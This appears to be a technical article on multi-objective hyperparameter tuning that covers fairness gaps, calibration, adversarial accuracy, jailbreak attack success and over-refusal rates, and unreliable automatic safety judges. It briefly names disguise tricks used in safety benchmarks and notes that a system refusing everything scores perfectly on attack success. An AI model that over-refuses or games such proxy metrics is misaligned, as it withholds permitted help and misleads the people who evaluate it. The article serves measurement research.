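# Multi-objective hyperparameter optimization with fairness, robustness and safety metrics

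## What it means to tune a model for more than one goal

Multi-objective hyperparameter optimization automatically searches for settings of a machine-learning system that do well on several measures at once. One measure is nearly always accuracy. Others might be how evenly a lending model treats men and women, how much of its accuracy an image classifier keeps on blurred photographs, or how often a chatbot answers a request it should refuse. Engineers have long tuned systems automatically for a single score, and tuning for several reuses most of the same methods.

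### Parameters, hyperparameters and trials

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts to fit data, such as the weights of a neural network. Hyperparameters are settings chosen outside training, such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), the depth of a decision tree, the mix of training data, or the threshold of a content filter. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, a survey by Karl, Pielok and colleagues (2022), calls parameters and hyperparameters the first and second levels of a learning system. A configuration is one choice of values for all the hyperparameters being tuned.

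Even simple models have many hyperparameters. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment in which Yogatama and colleagues used logistic regression to classify product reviews as positive or negative. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word or phrase and turns the total into a probability. The model had seven hyperparameters, including the length of the phrases it counted, whether to drop very common words, and the strength of a penalty that keeps the weights small. With all seven tuned, it correctly classified 91.56 percent of a set of Amazon electronics reviews. Two convolutional neural networks, which are far more complex, reached 91.58 and 92.22 percent.

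Why training cannot simply learn these settings too is easiest to see from the penalty. Training minimizes a sum,

misfit to the data + λ × size of the weights,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. An algorithm free to choose λ as well would set it to the smallest permitted value whatever the data, because that always lowers the sum. The penalty exists to stop the model from fitting accidents of the training data, so its strength needs a judge that stands outside training.

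Practitioners usually split their data into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training set, then score each trained model on the validation set to choose between configurations. They use the test set only at the end, to evaluate the winning configuration. This last step is necessary because the winner's validation score overstates its performance. The best of a hundred configurations ranks first partly by luck on that particular data. Karl and colleagues warn that test data can also leak into training in less obvious ways, for instance when an analyst fills in missing values using averages over the whole data set before splitting it.

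A trial is then one round of training and scoring. If A is the training algorithm, D the training set, V the validation set and M the measure, a trial computes f(λ) = M(A(D, λ), V), where λ now stands for the whole configuration. There is no formula for f, so the only way to learn its value at a given λ is to run the trial, which can be slow. Franceschi and colleagues give a training time of more than two hours for one mid-sized image network on a small standard data set, using a rented cloud machine. If the system is a finished language model with adjustable instructions and tools around it, a trial involves no training, only running the system on a set of questions and scoring the answers.

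### Three ways to search

Grid search, the oldest approach, runs every combination of a few values the analyst lists for each hyperparameter. It is easy to program and to spread over many machines, but the number of trials multiplies with each added hyperparameter. Ten hyperparameters with two values each require 1,024 trials. Usually only a few hyperparameters matter, so much of that computation is wasted.

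Random search draws each configuration at random from the permitted ranges. Bergstra and Bengio argued for it in 2012 because it tries more distinct values of each hyperparameter than a grid with the same number of trials. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example with 60 trials and six hyperparameters, where a grid covers only about two values of each hyperparameter and random search covers 60. Franceschi and colleagues calculate how many draws are enough. Suppose three hyperparameters matter and a good result needs each of them in the right half of its range. One random draw succeeds with probability 1/8, so K draws all fail with probability (7/8)^K, which falls below 5 percent at K = 23. The number of draws needed rises quickly with the number of hyperparameters that matter and does not depend on the others.

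Model-guided search uses the results so far to decide where to look next. Its main form is Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past trials and uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to pick the next configuration. It typically needs fewer trials than random search, but they have to run more or less in sequence. Its best-known success is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Franceschi and colleagues report that tuning AlphaGo's hyperparameters this way raised its winning rate in self-play from 50 to 66.5 percent.

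Grid and random search carry over to several goals almost unchanged, since neither uses the scores to decide what to try. The analyst records every score for every trial and picks the winners afterwards, though "winner" needs a new definition. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mind the Gap* that any search method can be used this way.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

This example uses five invented configurations of a model that approves or refuses loans. Each has an error rate, which is the share of applicants the model gets wrong, and a fairness gap, which here is the difference in approval rates between two groups, and lower is better for both.

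| Configuration | Error | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| E | 0.22 | 0.05 |

One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. If c₁, …, cₘ are scores to minimize, λ dominates λ′ when cᵢ(λ) ≤ cᵢ(λ′) for every i and cⱼ(λ) < cⱼ(λ′) for some j. B dominates D because 0.16 < 0.17 and 0.11 < 0.12, and C dominates E because 0.20 < 0.22 and 0.04 < 0.05. Someone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to deploy D or E.

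None of A, B and C dominates another, so mathematicians call any two of them incomparable. A has the lowest error and the widest gap, C has the highest error and the narrowest gap, and B is in between on both. The Pareto front is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates, which here is A, B and C. (Karl and colleagues, more strictly, call the configurations the Pareto set and use "front" for their scores.) Moving from A to B raises the error by six points and narrows the gap by nine. Moving from B to C raises the error by four more points and narrows the gap by another seven. More computing can't settle whether either move is worth making, because that depends on how much a wrong decision harms the lender and the applicants, and on what the law requires.

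A front depends on which configurations have been tried. A sixth configuration at (0.15, 0.10) would dominate B and remove it from the front. The scores are also estimates. On a validation set of 1,000 applicants, an error rate of 0.16 has a standard error of about 0.012, slightly more than the margin by which B beats D. Scoring both models on the same applicants makes the comparison somewhat less noisy, but Feurer and colleagues show that configurations on the validation front can be dominated on test data.

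### Why one score is not enough

The evidence suggests that a search for the most accurate model won't reliably find one that is also good in other respects. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 0.759, with a standard deviation of 0.001. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, it averaged 0.197, with a standard deviation of 0.024, about 24 times as large. The correlation between the two accuracies was weak, so a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on pixelated ones.

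The same team found a similar spread in language. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 0.960 and 0.965, but the models differed a great deal in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations in the United States ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. If such a procedure measures only accuracy, the resulting model's other qualities are left to chance.

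Hyperparameters, like seeds, are a source of such variation. In *Fair Bayesian Optimization* (2021), Perrone, Donini and colleagues trained models with random configurations to predict whether offenders would reoffend, and models of similar accuracy had widely different fairness gaps. One random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) had an accuracy of 0.69 and a gap of 0.13, and another had an accuracy of 0.67 and a gap of 0.04. An analyst tuning for accuracy alone would have chosen the first without learning that a fairer model was nearly as accurate. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), analysts usually minimize the error and never look at how much fairness varies among models that are about equally good.

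*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) gives a kind of upper limit on how much a deliberate search could improve fairness. The method starts from the most accurate classifier that can be estimated and reverses individual decisions, beginning with those that reduce accuracy least, until the approval rates of two groups match. Reversing the decision on an applicant with a 52 percent chance of repaying loses an average of 0.04 correct decisions, because the two answers were almost equally likely to be right. At 95 percent, the loss is 0.90. Most data sets contain plenty of near-ties, and on two of the three examined, closing the gap completely lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On the third, it lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Models drawn at random from the equally accurate ones came nowhere near this result. These figures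 overstate what tuning can do, because the calculation allows any pattern of decisions, including patterns that no ordinary training run would produce.

Random variation also makes tuning harder. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the random seed. An engineer who ran two configurations once each and saw that difference might well attribute it to the settings.

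### From loan models to language-model systems

Tuning for fairness dates from about 2019, when Chakraborty and colleagues published the earliest such paper that Feurer and colleagues list. The first systems worked on tables of facts about people, such as credit or criminal-justice records. By 2021 researchers were stating the problem in two ways. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) maximizes predictive performance and fairness together, while Perrone and colleagues set a limit on the fairness gap and looked for the most accurate model within it. A 2022 survey by Karl and colleagues also covered robustness and interpretability, but only for models that learn from labelled examples.

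Language models added new things to tune. In *Faster, Cheaper, Better*, Barker, Bell and colleagues (2025) tuned a whole question-answering system that looks up passages in a document and passes them to a language model. The settings they tuned included the choice of model and the size of the passages, and their four objectives were cost, response time, safety and helpfulness. They gave each search method 50 trials and kept separate questions for the final test. Their safety objective covered only the risk that an answer contains claims the passages do not support, and they acknowledge that it leaves out toxic answers and leaks of private data.

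By autumn 2026 the search had moved on to the instructions and code around language models that carry out multi-step tasks. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, had one AI system rewrite the program that surrounds another, with accuracy, safety and the amount of text processed as objectives. Their version scored 0.781 on safety, against 0.569 for a comparable search on accuracy alone, though each task had only 50 held-out examples. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MOAE*, keep every non-dominated candidate during the search and apply a preference between goals only when choosing which one to use. Plenty of current work does not involve safety. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026), on assigning models to the different jobs in such a system, describes research that trades accuracy against money and response time.

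All of this work raises two questions. The first is whether a method finds better trade-offs. A method that takes a lender from A to C has moved along the existing front, while one that finds the configuration at (0.15, 0.10) has improved on it. A claim of improvement is meaningful only against a fair baseline, such as random search with the same number of trials. The second question is whether the chosen model behaves better or only scores better. Every extra objective is a measurable proxy for the quality people care about, and the gap between them can be large. For example, a system could get a perfect score on Barker and colleagues' safety metric and still give a customer's records to a stranger.

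## Measuring fairness, calibration, robustness and refusal

A search compares configurations by their scores, so each quality needs a numerical measure before the search starts. The loan example above measured fairness as the difference in approval rates between two groups. Several other fairness gaps are in common use, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Results for robustness and refusal can also depend on the choice of measure.

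### Three fairness gaps

Let Y be 1 for an applicant who would repay a loan and 0 for one who would not. Let Ŷ be 1 if the model approves the application, and let G be the applicant's group. The statistical parity difference compares approval rates:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2)|.

The equal opportunity difference compares approval rates only among people who would repay:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 2)|.

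A lending model's true positive rate is the share of good borrowers it approves, and its false positive rate is the share of bad borrowers it approves. Equalized odds requires both rates to match across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

Equalized odds involves two gaps between groups, one in true positive rate and one in false positive rate, and an analyst who wants a single number has to combine them. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source Python library, takes the larger gap. Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes*, average the two absolute values. AIF360, another toolkit, has a function that averages the gaps with their signs. Suppose a model is more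 accurate for group 1, with a true positive rate 0.10 higher and a false positive rate 0.10 lower than for group 2. The first two methods both give 0.10. The signed average gives 0, so a search that used it would rank this model as perfectly fair. Perrone and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting each gap separately.

In lending, statistical parity doesn't take repayment into account. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Statistical parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. The argument for it, from Fairlearn, is that past data may be biased, or may accurately record an unjust situation. Equal opportunity and equalized odds rely on recorded outcomes, which can be a weakness because a lender finds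 out whether people repay only if it lends to them.

### Why the gaps cannot all close

Suppose two groups each have 100 loan applicants, and 50 in group 1 and 30 in group 2 would repay, so the groups' base rates are 50 and 30 percent. In group 1, the model approves 40 of the 50 applicants who would repay and 10 of the 50 who would not. The table shows three ways the model could treat group 2. In each, it approves 24 of the 30 applicants who would repay, which is 80 percent, as in group 1. Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay.

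| | Group 1 | Group 2, equal error rates | Group 2, equal precision | Group 2, equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Bad borrowers approved | 10 of 50 | 14 of 70 | 6 of 70 | 26 of 70 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 9% | 37% |
| Precision | 80% | 63% | 80% | 48% |

With equal error rates, group 2 has an approval rate 12 points lower and more failed loans. Equal precision limits group 2's approvals to 30 percent. With equal approval rates, 26 people in group 2 receive loans they will not repay, which hurts both them and the lender.

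A little algebra shows that the conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. If p is a group's base rate, its approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by

(p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR),

which here is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. With different base rates, this is zero only if TPR equals FPR. Such a model approves good and bad borrowers equally often, so it is no help in telling them apart.

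Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the matching identity for precision:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR.

If two groups have the same precision and TPR but different p, their FPRs must differ. Chouldechova used this to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal precision and TPR would make the FPR for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants. The TPR was also higher for Black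 defendants, which widened the gap.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the result from yes-or-no decisions to scores. It considers three criteria. The first requires the scores to have the same distribution in both groups, the second requires this only among people with the same outcome, and the third requires a given score to imply the same chance of the outcome in each group. When base rates differ, no score that is informative but imperfect can meet any two of them. The paper also proves that passing a finite list of criteria never certifies a model as fair, even when base rates are equal. Each criterion compares the average of one quantity across the groups, and groups whose data differ at all will differ on some quantity that is not on the list. Some of those differences will be harmless, and checklists are still useful for finding known problems.

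These theorems are about exact equality, but tuning usually allows some tolerance. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) shows that with a small margin of error, many models can have nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and precision at once, even when base rates differ moderately. In the loan example, raising group 2's base rate from 30 to 45 percent while keeping error rates equal would shrink the approval gap from 12 points to 3 and the precision gap from 17 points to about 3. It is sensible to check the difference in base rates before assuming that a conflict is serious.

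When fairness definitions seriously conflict, someone has to decide which gap matters most, based on what a mistake does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for decisions about detention. It recommends calibration for a score that a doctor reads against one threshold. Robertson and colleagues describe a university that equalizes admission rates by admitting underqualified students from a disadvantaged group. If those students then fail, their records seem to confirm the prejudice against the group. Perrone and colleagues conclude that people, not an automatic agent, have to choose the fairness definition.

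Perrone and colleagues cite the four-fifths rule in US employment law as an example of a limit set by regulation. Under this rule, a selection rate for one group below 80 percent of another's is initial evidence of discrimination. The equal-error column above would fail, since 38/50 is 0.76. But Fairlearn's guide argues that the rule has no validity outside its original setting, and that even there breaking it does not prove discrimination.

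### Calibration error

A model is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence, 80 percent are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use a measure called expected calibration error. It sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where bin b holds n_b predictions. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 0.9 confidence and gets 48 right, and 40 predictions at 0.6 confidence and gets 26 right. The mismatches are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, which is the largest mismatch in any bin and here is 0.10.

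The result depends on the bins. If a single bin held all 100 predictions, average confidence would be 0.78 and accuracy 0.74, for an ECE of 0.04, because underconfidence in one set of predictions would cancel some of the overconfidence in the other. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that the original definition leaves room for interpretation in how to bin predictions and how to treat more than two classes. An analyst should therefore fix the bins before the search. A model that is overconfident about one group and underconfident about another may also look well calibrated overall.

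### Worst-group and adversarial accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, min over g of accuracy_g. The groups can be made up of people or of other data, such as photographs taken at night or reviews written in a particular dialect. If a classifier is right on 95 percent of common photographs and 50 percent of rare ones, and 5 percent of photographs are rare, its average accuracy is about 0.93 and its worst-group accuracy is 0.50.

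Adversarial accuracy is the share of examples that the model gets right even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each one:

(1/n) × Σ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[h(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ].

Here h is the classifier, xᵢ an input with correct label yᵢ, and δ a change no larger than ε. The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. For images, ε might limit how much any pixel's value can change. Nobody can try every δ on a large network, so researchers run an attack algorithm and count the examples the network still classifies correctly. A weak attack misses some changes that would have caused errors, so the measured accuracy can be too high but not too low. Two configurations' results are comparable only if they were measured with the same attack, ε and amount of computing.

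### Attack success and refusal

For language models, the attack success rate is

(harmful or adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer) / (harmful or adversarial prompts tried).

The refusal rate is the share of all prompts that the model declines to answer, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it declines. The most useful test prompts for over-refusal sound dangerous but are harmless, such as "How do I kill a frozen computer process?"

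A model can refuse more often than another and still give more unsafe answers. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 9,415 risky Chinese prompts to four models. Kimi-K2.5 refused 32 percent of them and DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 12 percent, but Kimi had the larger share of unsafe answers, 28 percent against 24 percent. They counted refusals by searching for key phrases, a common method that can miscount an answer that opens with an apology and then complies. Because every prompt was risky, they warn against reading any of their figures as an over-refusal rate.

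The choice of prompts can change which model looks safer. On Yang and colleagues' 538 plainly worded prompts, 3.4 percent of DeepSeek's answers were unsafe, compared with 1.9 percent of Kimi's. On 8,877 versions of the same prompts, disguised with tricks such as role play, encoding and acrostics, 25 percent of DeepSeek's answers were unsafe, compared with 30 percent of Kimi's.

An attack success rate is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if any attempt produces an answer flagged as harmful, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). One common attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per prompt. If the program that checks the answers wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, 100 harmless answers have a 63 percent chance of including at least one false flag.

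### Useless models with good scores

Every measure so far that targets a gap or a single kind of mistake has a useless model that scores perfectly on it.

| Measure | A useless model with a perfect score | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three fairness gaps | Approves everyone, or no one | Error rate for each outcome |
| Calibration error | Gives every applicant the average chance of repaying | Accuracy, or a score that rewards informative predictions |
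| Difference in accuracy between groups | Guesses by coin flip | Worst-group accuracy |
| Accuracy lost under attack | Always gives the same label | Adversarial accuracy |
| Attack success rate | Refuses everything | Over-refusal rate |
| Over-refusal rate | Answers everything | Attack success rate |

A tuner can produce such models by accident. A decision threshold at one end of its range approves everyone, and a very strong weight penalty makes predictions nearly constant. A search that minimizes only the fairness gap can select these settings because they make the gap small.

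A model that approves every applicant can score well on both overall accuracy and fairness. If 90 percent of applicants repay, it has an accuracy of 0.90 and no fairness gap. Balanced accuracy handles this better because it averages the share of good borrowers approved and the share of bad borrowers rejected, which gives this model a score of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

Mukherjee and Tanjim use the same idea for refusal. Half of their safety score is the share of unsafe requests that the system refuses, and half is the share of matched harmless requests that it helps with, with half credit for partial answers. The requests in a pair differ in who is asking. For example, a request to buy a bottle of tequila is unsafe if the user has mentioned having hepatitis, and harmless if the user has no such condition. A system that refuses at random with probability q scores 0.5 on average, because it earns q/2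 on the unsafe half and (1 − q)/2 on the harmless half. Refusing everything or answering everything also scores 0.5. The accuracy-only search scored 0.569, which is only slightly better.

Averaging the refusal rate on unsafe requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones can hide a large gap between them. A system that refuses every unsafe request but helps with only 56 percent of harmless ones scores 0.78, the same as one that handles 78 percent of each correctly. Recording both rates for every trial shows the difference and requires no extra evaluation.

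### How much data a score needs

A rate p measured on n independent cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For an attack success rate of 0.4, that is 0.155 on 10 prompts, 0.069 on 50 and 0.022 on 500. A 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a measured rate of 0.4 on 10 prompts is compatible with true rates of both 0.15 and 0.65. Rates near zero need a different method, because the formula gives an error of zero when no attack succeeds. If none of 50 attacks succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

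The standard error of a gap between two groups is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

With groups of 200 and 40 people and approval rates near 0.5, the standard error of the measured gap in approval rates is √(0.00125 + 0.00625) ≈ 0.087, which is too large to check a limit of 0.05. Because the gap is an absolute value, noise also inflates it on average. For a model with no true gap, the average measured gap would be about 0.07, and the model would fail the limit 56 percent of the time. A model with a true gap of 0.10 would pass 24 percent of the time.

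Adding people to the larger group barely helps, because the 40 people in the smaller group already contribute a standard error of 0.079. With equal groups and rates near 0.5, a 95 percent interval within 0.05 on each side takes about 770 people per group. Measuring equal opportunity takes even more, because it uses only people who would repay. If 30 percent of a group of 40 would repay, its true positive rate is estimated from only 12 people.

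Other measures have similar biases. If ten groups of 50 each have a true accuracy of 0.90, the lowest of the ten measured accuracies will average about 0.83 by chance. Calibration error also adds up absolute differences, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.045 if its 500 predictions fell evenly into ten bins of equal width. Fairlearn's guide warns about testing many small subgroups because false alarms become more likely. At the usual 5 percent level, ten independent comparisons have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one.

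All these figures assume independent cases and a fixed model. The 8,877 disguised prompts in Yang and colleagues' test all come from 538 originals, so they carry less information than 8,877 unrelated prompts would. Retraining the same configuration with another seed adds variation that more test data cannot remove. A search also adds bias, because it selects the trial with the best score, and that score is partly due to luck.

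### When the judge is wrong

Checking thousands of answers by hand for every trial would cost too much, so most teams use an automatic judge, either a small classifier built for the purpose or a general language model with grading instructions. Yang and colleagues tested seven classifiers on 35,508 answers to disguised prompts. About 20 percent of the answers were unsafe. The table shows the unsafe-answer rate that three of the classifiers would have reported, calculated from their error rates.

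| Judge | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Unsafe rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 82% | 7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 83% | 23% |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 34% | 64% |
| Labels everything safe | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% |

The last row shows a hypothetical judge for comparison. Six of the seven real judges had accuracies between 80 and 84 percent, hardly better than this useless one, so accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge when most answers are safe. YuFeng-XGuard comes close to the right total partly by luck, because it wrongly flags only slightly more answers than it misses and these errors largely cancel. The error rates are approximate because the reference labels came largely from other AI models, with three experts checking samples.

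*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested automatic judges against human labels. Its researchers attacked four open-weight models and had people grade 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful. The graders found only 1,437 of them (22 percent) harmful. Four other judges then did little better than chance on a balanced subset of the answers. The test was unusually hard because one judge had already flagged every answer as harmful, and ordinary answers should be easier. But it resembles a hyperparameter search, where the highest-scoring answers get the most attention. Agreement between judges was not a reliable sign that they were right, and averaging several judges did not fix the errors.

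Newer and larger models still make many mistakes as judges. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models on judging conversations between people and AI companions. They flagged between 3 and 90 percent of the harmless conversations, with GPT-5.4 at 26 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 at 23 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9 percent. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found language models unreliable at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting overt harm such as violence.

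Judges don't all err in the same direction. *SARSteer* (2025) compared one judge's verdicts with people's on 500 answers and found 43 false alarms and 3 misses, so its attack success rates were overestimates. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well models respect human rights, three of the judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. One of them, Fanar, missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm, or about five when its instructions included examples.

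If the error rates are known, a correction is possible. Let s be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and f the share of harmless answers that it flags. A true harmful rate θ then produces an observed rate of θs + (1 − θ)f, and solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and f from a human-labelled sample and including that sample's uncertainty in the confidence interval. For WildGuard, the formula gives (0.071 − 0.031)/(0.231 − 0.031) = 0.20, which is correct. But dividing by s − f, which is 0.2 here, multiplies the standard error by five. On 500 prompts it grows from about 0.011 to 0.057, even if s and f are known exactly. A weak judge therefore needs far more prompts than a good one for the same precision.

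The correction also assumes that s and f are the same for every model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against this assumption and shows that when two models are nearly tied, a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead. Near-ties are common in tuning, and configurations can differ in the length and style of their answers as well as in their safety. Few teams could afford human labels for every trial, but labelling a sample of answers from each of the last few candidates is cheaper and would show whether s and f differ between them.

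## Constraint, weighted sum or Pareto front

Once each trial has several scores, the analyst has to define what makes one configuration better than another. The usual options are to optimize a weighted sum of the scores, to optimize one score while limiting the others, or to keep every configuration that no other dominates. The table shows each option for two scores to minimize, such as error c₁ and fairness gap c₂.

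| Formulation | Problem | What the user decides beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Minimize w × c₁(λ) + (1 − w) × c₂(λ) | The weight w and the scale of each score | One configuration |
| Constraint | Minimize c₁(λ) subject to c₂(λ) ≤ ε | Which score to limit, and the limit ε | One configuration, or none |
| Pareto front | Find every λ that no other λ′ dominates | Which scores to count | A set of configurations |

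With grid or random search, the analyst can wait until the trials are finished to choose between a constraint, a weighted sum and a Pareto front. In model-guided search, the formulation determines where the trials go, so a poor choice can use up the whole budget in the wrong region.

### Weighted sums

With a weight of w = 0.6 on error and 0.4 on the fairness gap, one point of error counts as much as 1.5 points of fairness gap. A weighted sum suits problems where such an exchange rate exists. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* gives the example of an organization that will spend a fixed dollar amount for each person in a disadvantaged group whom it avoids wrongly flagging.

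Without a known price, people often try several weights and look at the winners. This can miss good configurations. The loan models A, B and C from the first section have these sums:

- A: 0.10w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.20 − 0.10w
- B: 0.16w + 0.11(1 − w) = 0.11 + 0.05w
- C: 0.20w + 0.04(1 − w) = 0.04 + 0.16w

B has a better weighted sum than A only if w is below 0.60, and a better one than C only if w is above 0.64. No weight meets both conditions, so the weighted sum never selects B, even though B is on the Pareto front. Moving from A to B adds 0.67 points of error for each point of gap closed, while moving from B to C adds only 0.57, so any weight that favors the first step also favors the second.

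On a graph with error on one axis and the gap on the other, a straight line from A to C passes through a gap of 0.104 at B's error of 0.16. B's gap is 0.11, so B is on the front but slightly above the line, where no weighted sum can select it. A lender could match B's error with a smaller gap by sending a random 40 percent of applicants to model A and the rest to model C. The gap would be 0.104 if both models favour the same group. But the same applicant might then get a loan one day and a refusal the next, which Perrone and colleagues count as a drawback of randomized classifiers. A lender that rules out randomizing and needs a gap below 0.12 would want B. If it had searched with weighted sums and found only A and C, it would have to accept four more points of error.

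How much this matters depends on the shape of the front. *Promoting Fairness* uses a weighted sum because the fronts it found, after training 10,000 configurations on each of three data sets, were mostly convex (free of dents). On a convex front, each configuration can be selected with some weight. But a front built from a few dozen trials will often have small dents by chance. B's dent is 0.006 deep, far less than the error in a fairness gap measured on a few hundred people, so it might well disappear in a new sample of applicants.

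Other formulas can select configurations that lie in dents in the front. One scores each configuration by the larger of its two weighted terms, max(w × c₁, (1 − w) × c₂). With w = 0.4, A scores 0.12, B scores 0.066 and C scores 0.08, so B wins. *Promoting Fairness* considers related formulas that raise the scores to a power before adding them, but keeps the plain sum because earlier research found that high powers slow the search.

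Rescaling a score also changes its weight, sometimes without anyone noticing. With equal weights and both scores written as fractions, C has the lowest sum at 0.12, against 0.135 for B and 0.15 for A. If the analyst records error in percentage points and leaves the gap as a fraction, A has the lowest sum at 5.1, against 8.06 for B and 10.02 for C, because the gap then adds little to the sum.

A common remedy is to rescale each metric so that the best trial gets 0 and the worst gets 1. Applied to all five loan models with equal weights, this again favours C, which scores 0.42 against 0.47 for B and 0.50 for A. Now suppose the search tries a sixth model, F, with an error of 0.15 and a gap of 0.60. A dominates F, so nobody would deploy it. But F widens the range of gaps so much that A's gap of 0.20 rescales to a small value, and the ranking reverses, with A scoring 0.14, B 0.31 and C 0.42. Fixing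 both scales before the search avoids this.

*Promoting Fairness* also tries adjusting the weight automatically. It maximizes a performance score and a fairness score, both between 0 and 1, and sets the weight on performance to

0.5 + 0.5 × (average fairness so far − average performance so far).

If fairness has averaged 0.45 and performance 0.15, performance gets a weight of 0.65. Feedzai, the company behind the paper, tested this weighting on bank account applications, where the model had to catch fraud without wrongly rejecting one age group more than another. With equal weights, the chosen models caught 52.6 percent of the fraud and scored 81.3 out of 100 for fairness. With the automatic weight, they caught 64.0 percent and scored 74.2. Neither result dominates the other, so choosing between them still means deciding how much fraud detection to give up for fairness.

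### Constraints

With a limit of 0.12 on the fairness gap, the most accurate acceptable loan model is B. A limit of 0.10 gives C, a limit of 0.20 gives A, and no model meets a limit of 0.03. With two scores, setting the limit to the gap of any configuration on the Pareto front selects that configuration, so constraints can find configurations in non-convex parts of the front. Rescaling a score doesn't change the selection, as long as the analyst converts the limit too.

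Once a model meets a constraint, further improvement on that metric doesn't affect its ranking. If the gap must be at most 0.12, a model with an error of 0.160 and a gap of 0.11 beats one with an error of 0.161 and a gap of 0.01, although most people would prefer the second. A slightly tighter limit can also raise the best available error sharply, for example from 0.16 to 0.20 when the limit drops from 0.11 to 0.10. A constraint therefore works best when the limit comes from outside the search, such as from a contract or a law.

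Perrone and colleagues have laws in mind, such as the four-fifths (80 percent) rule for hiring. That rule limits the ratio of two groups' selection rates, so a limit on the difference between the rates is not equivalent. If the higher rate is 50 percent, the rule allows a gap of 10 percentage points, but if it is 10 percent, the rule allows only 2. The limit of 0.05 that Perrone and colleagues use in their main experiments matches the rule only when the higher rate is 25 percent. A model with selection rates of 10 and 5 percent would meet their limit but fail the rule, because the ratio is only 50 percent.

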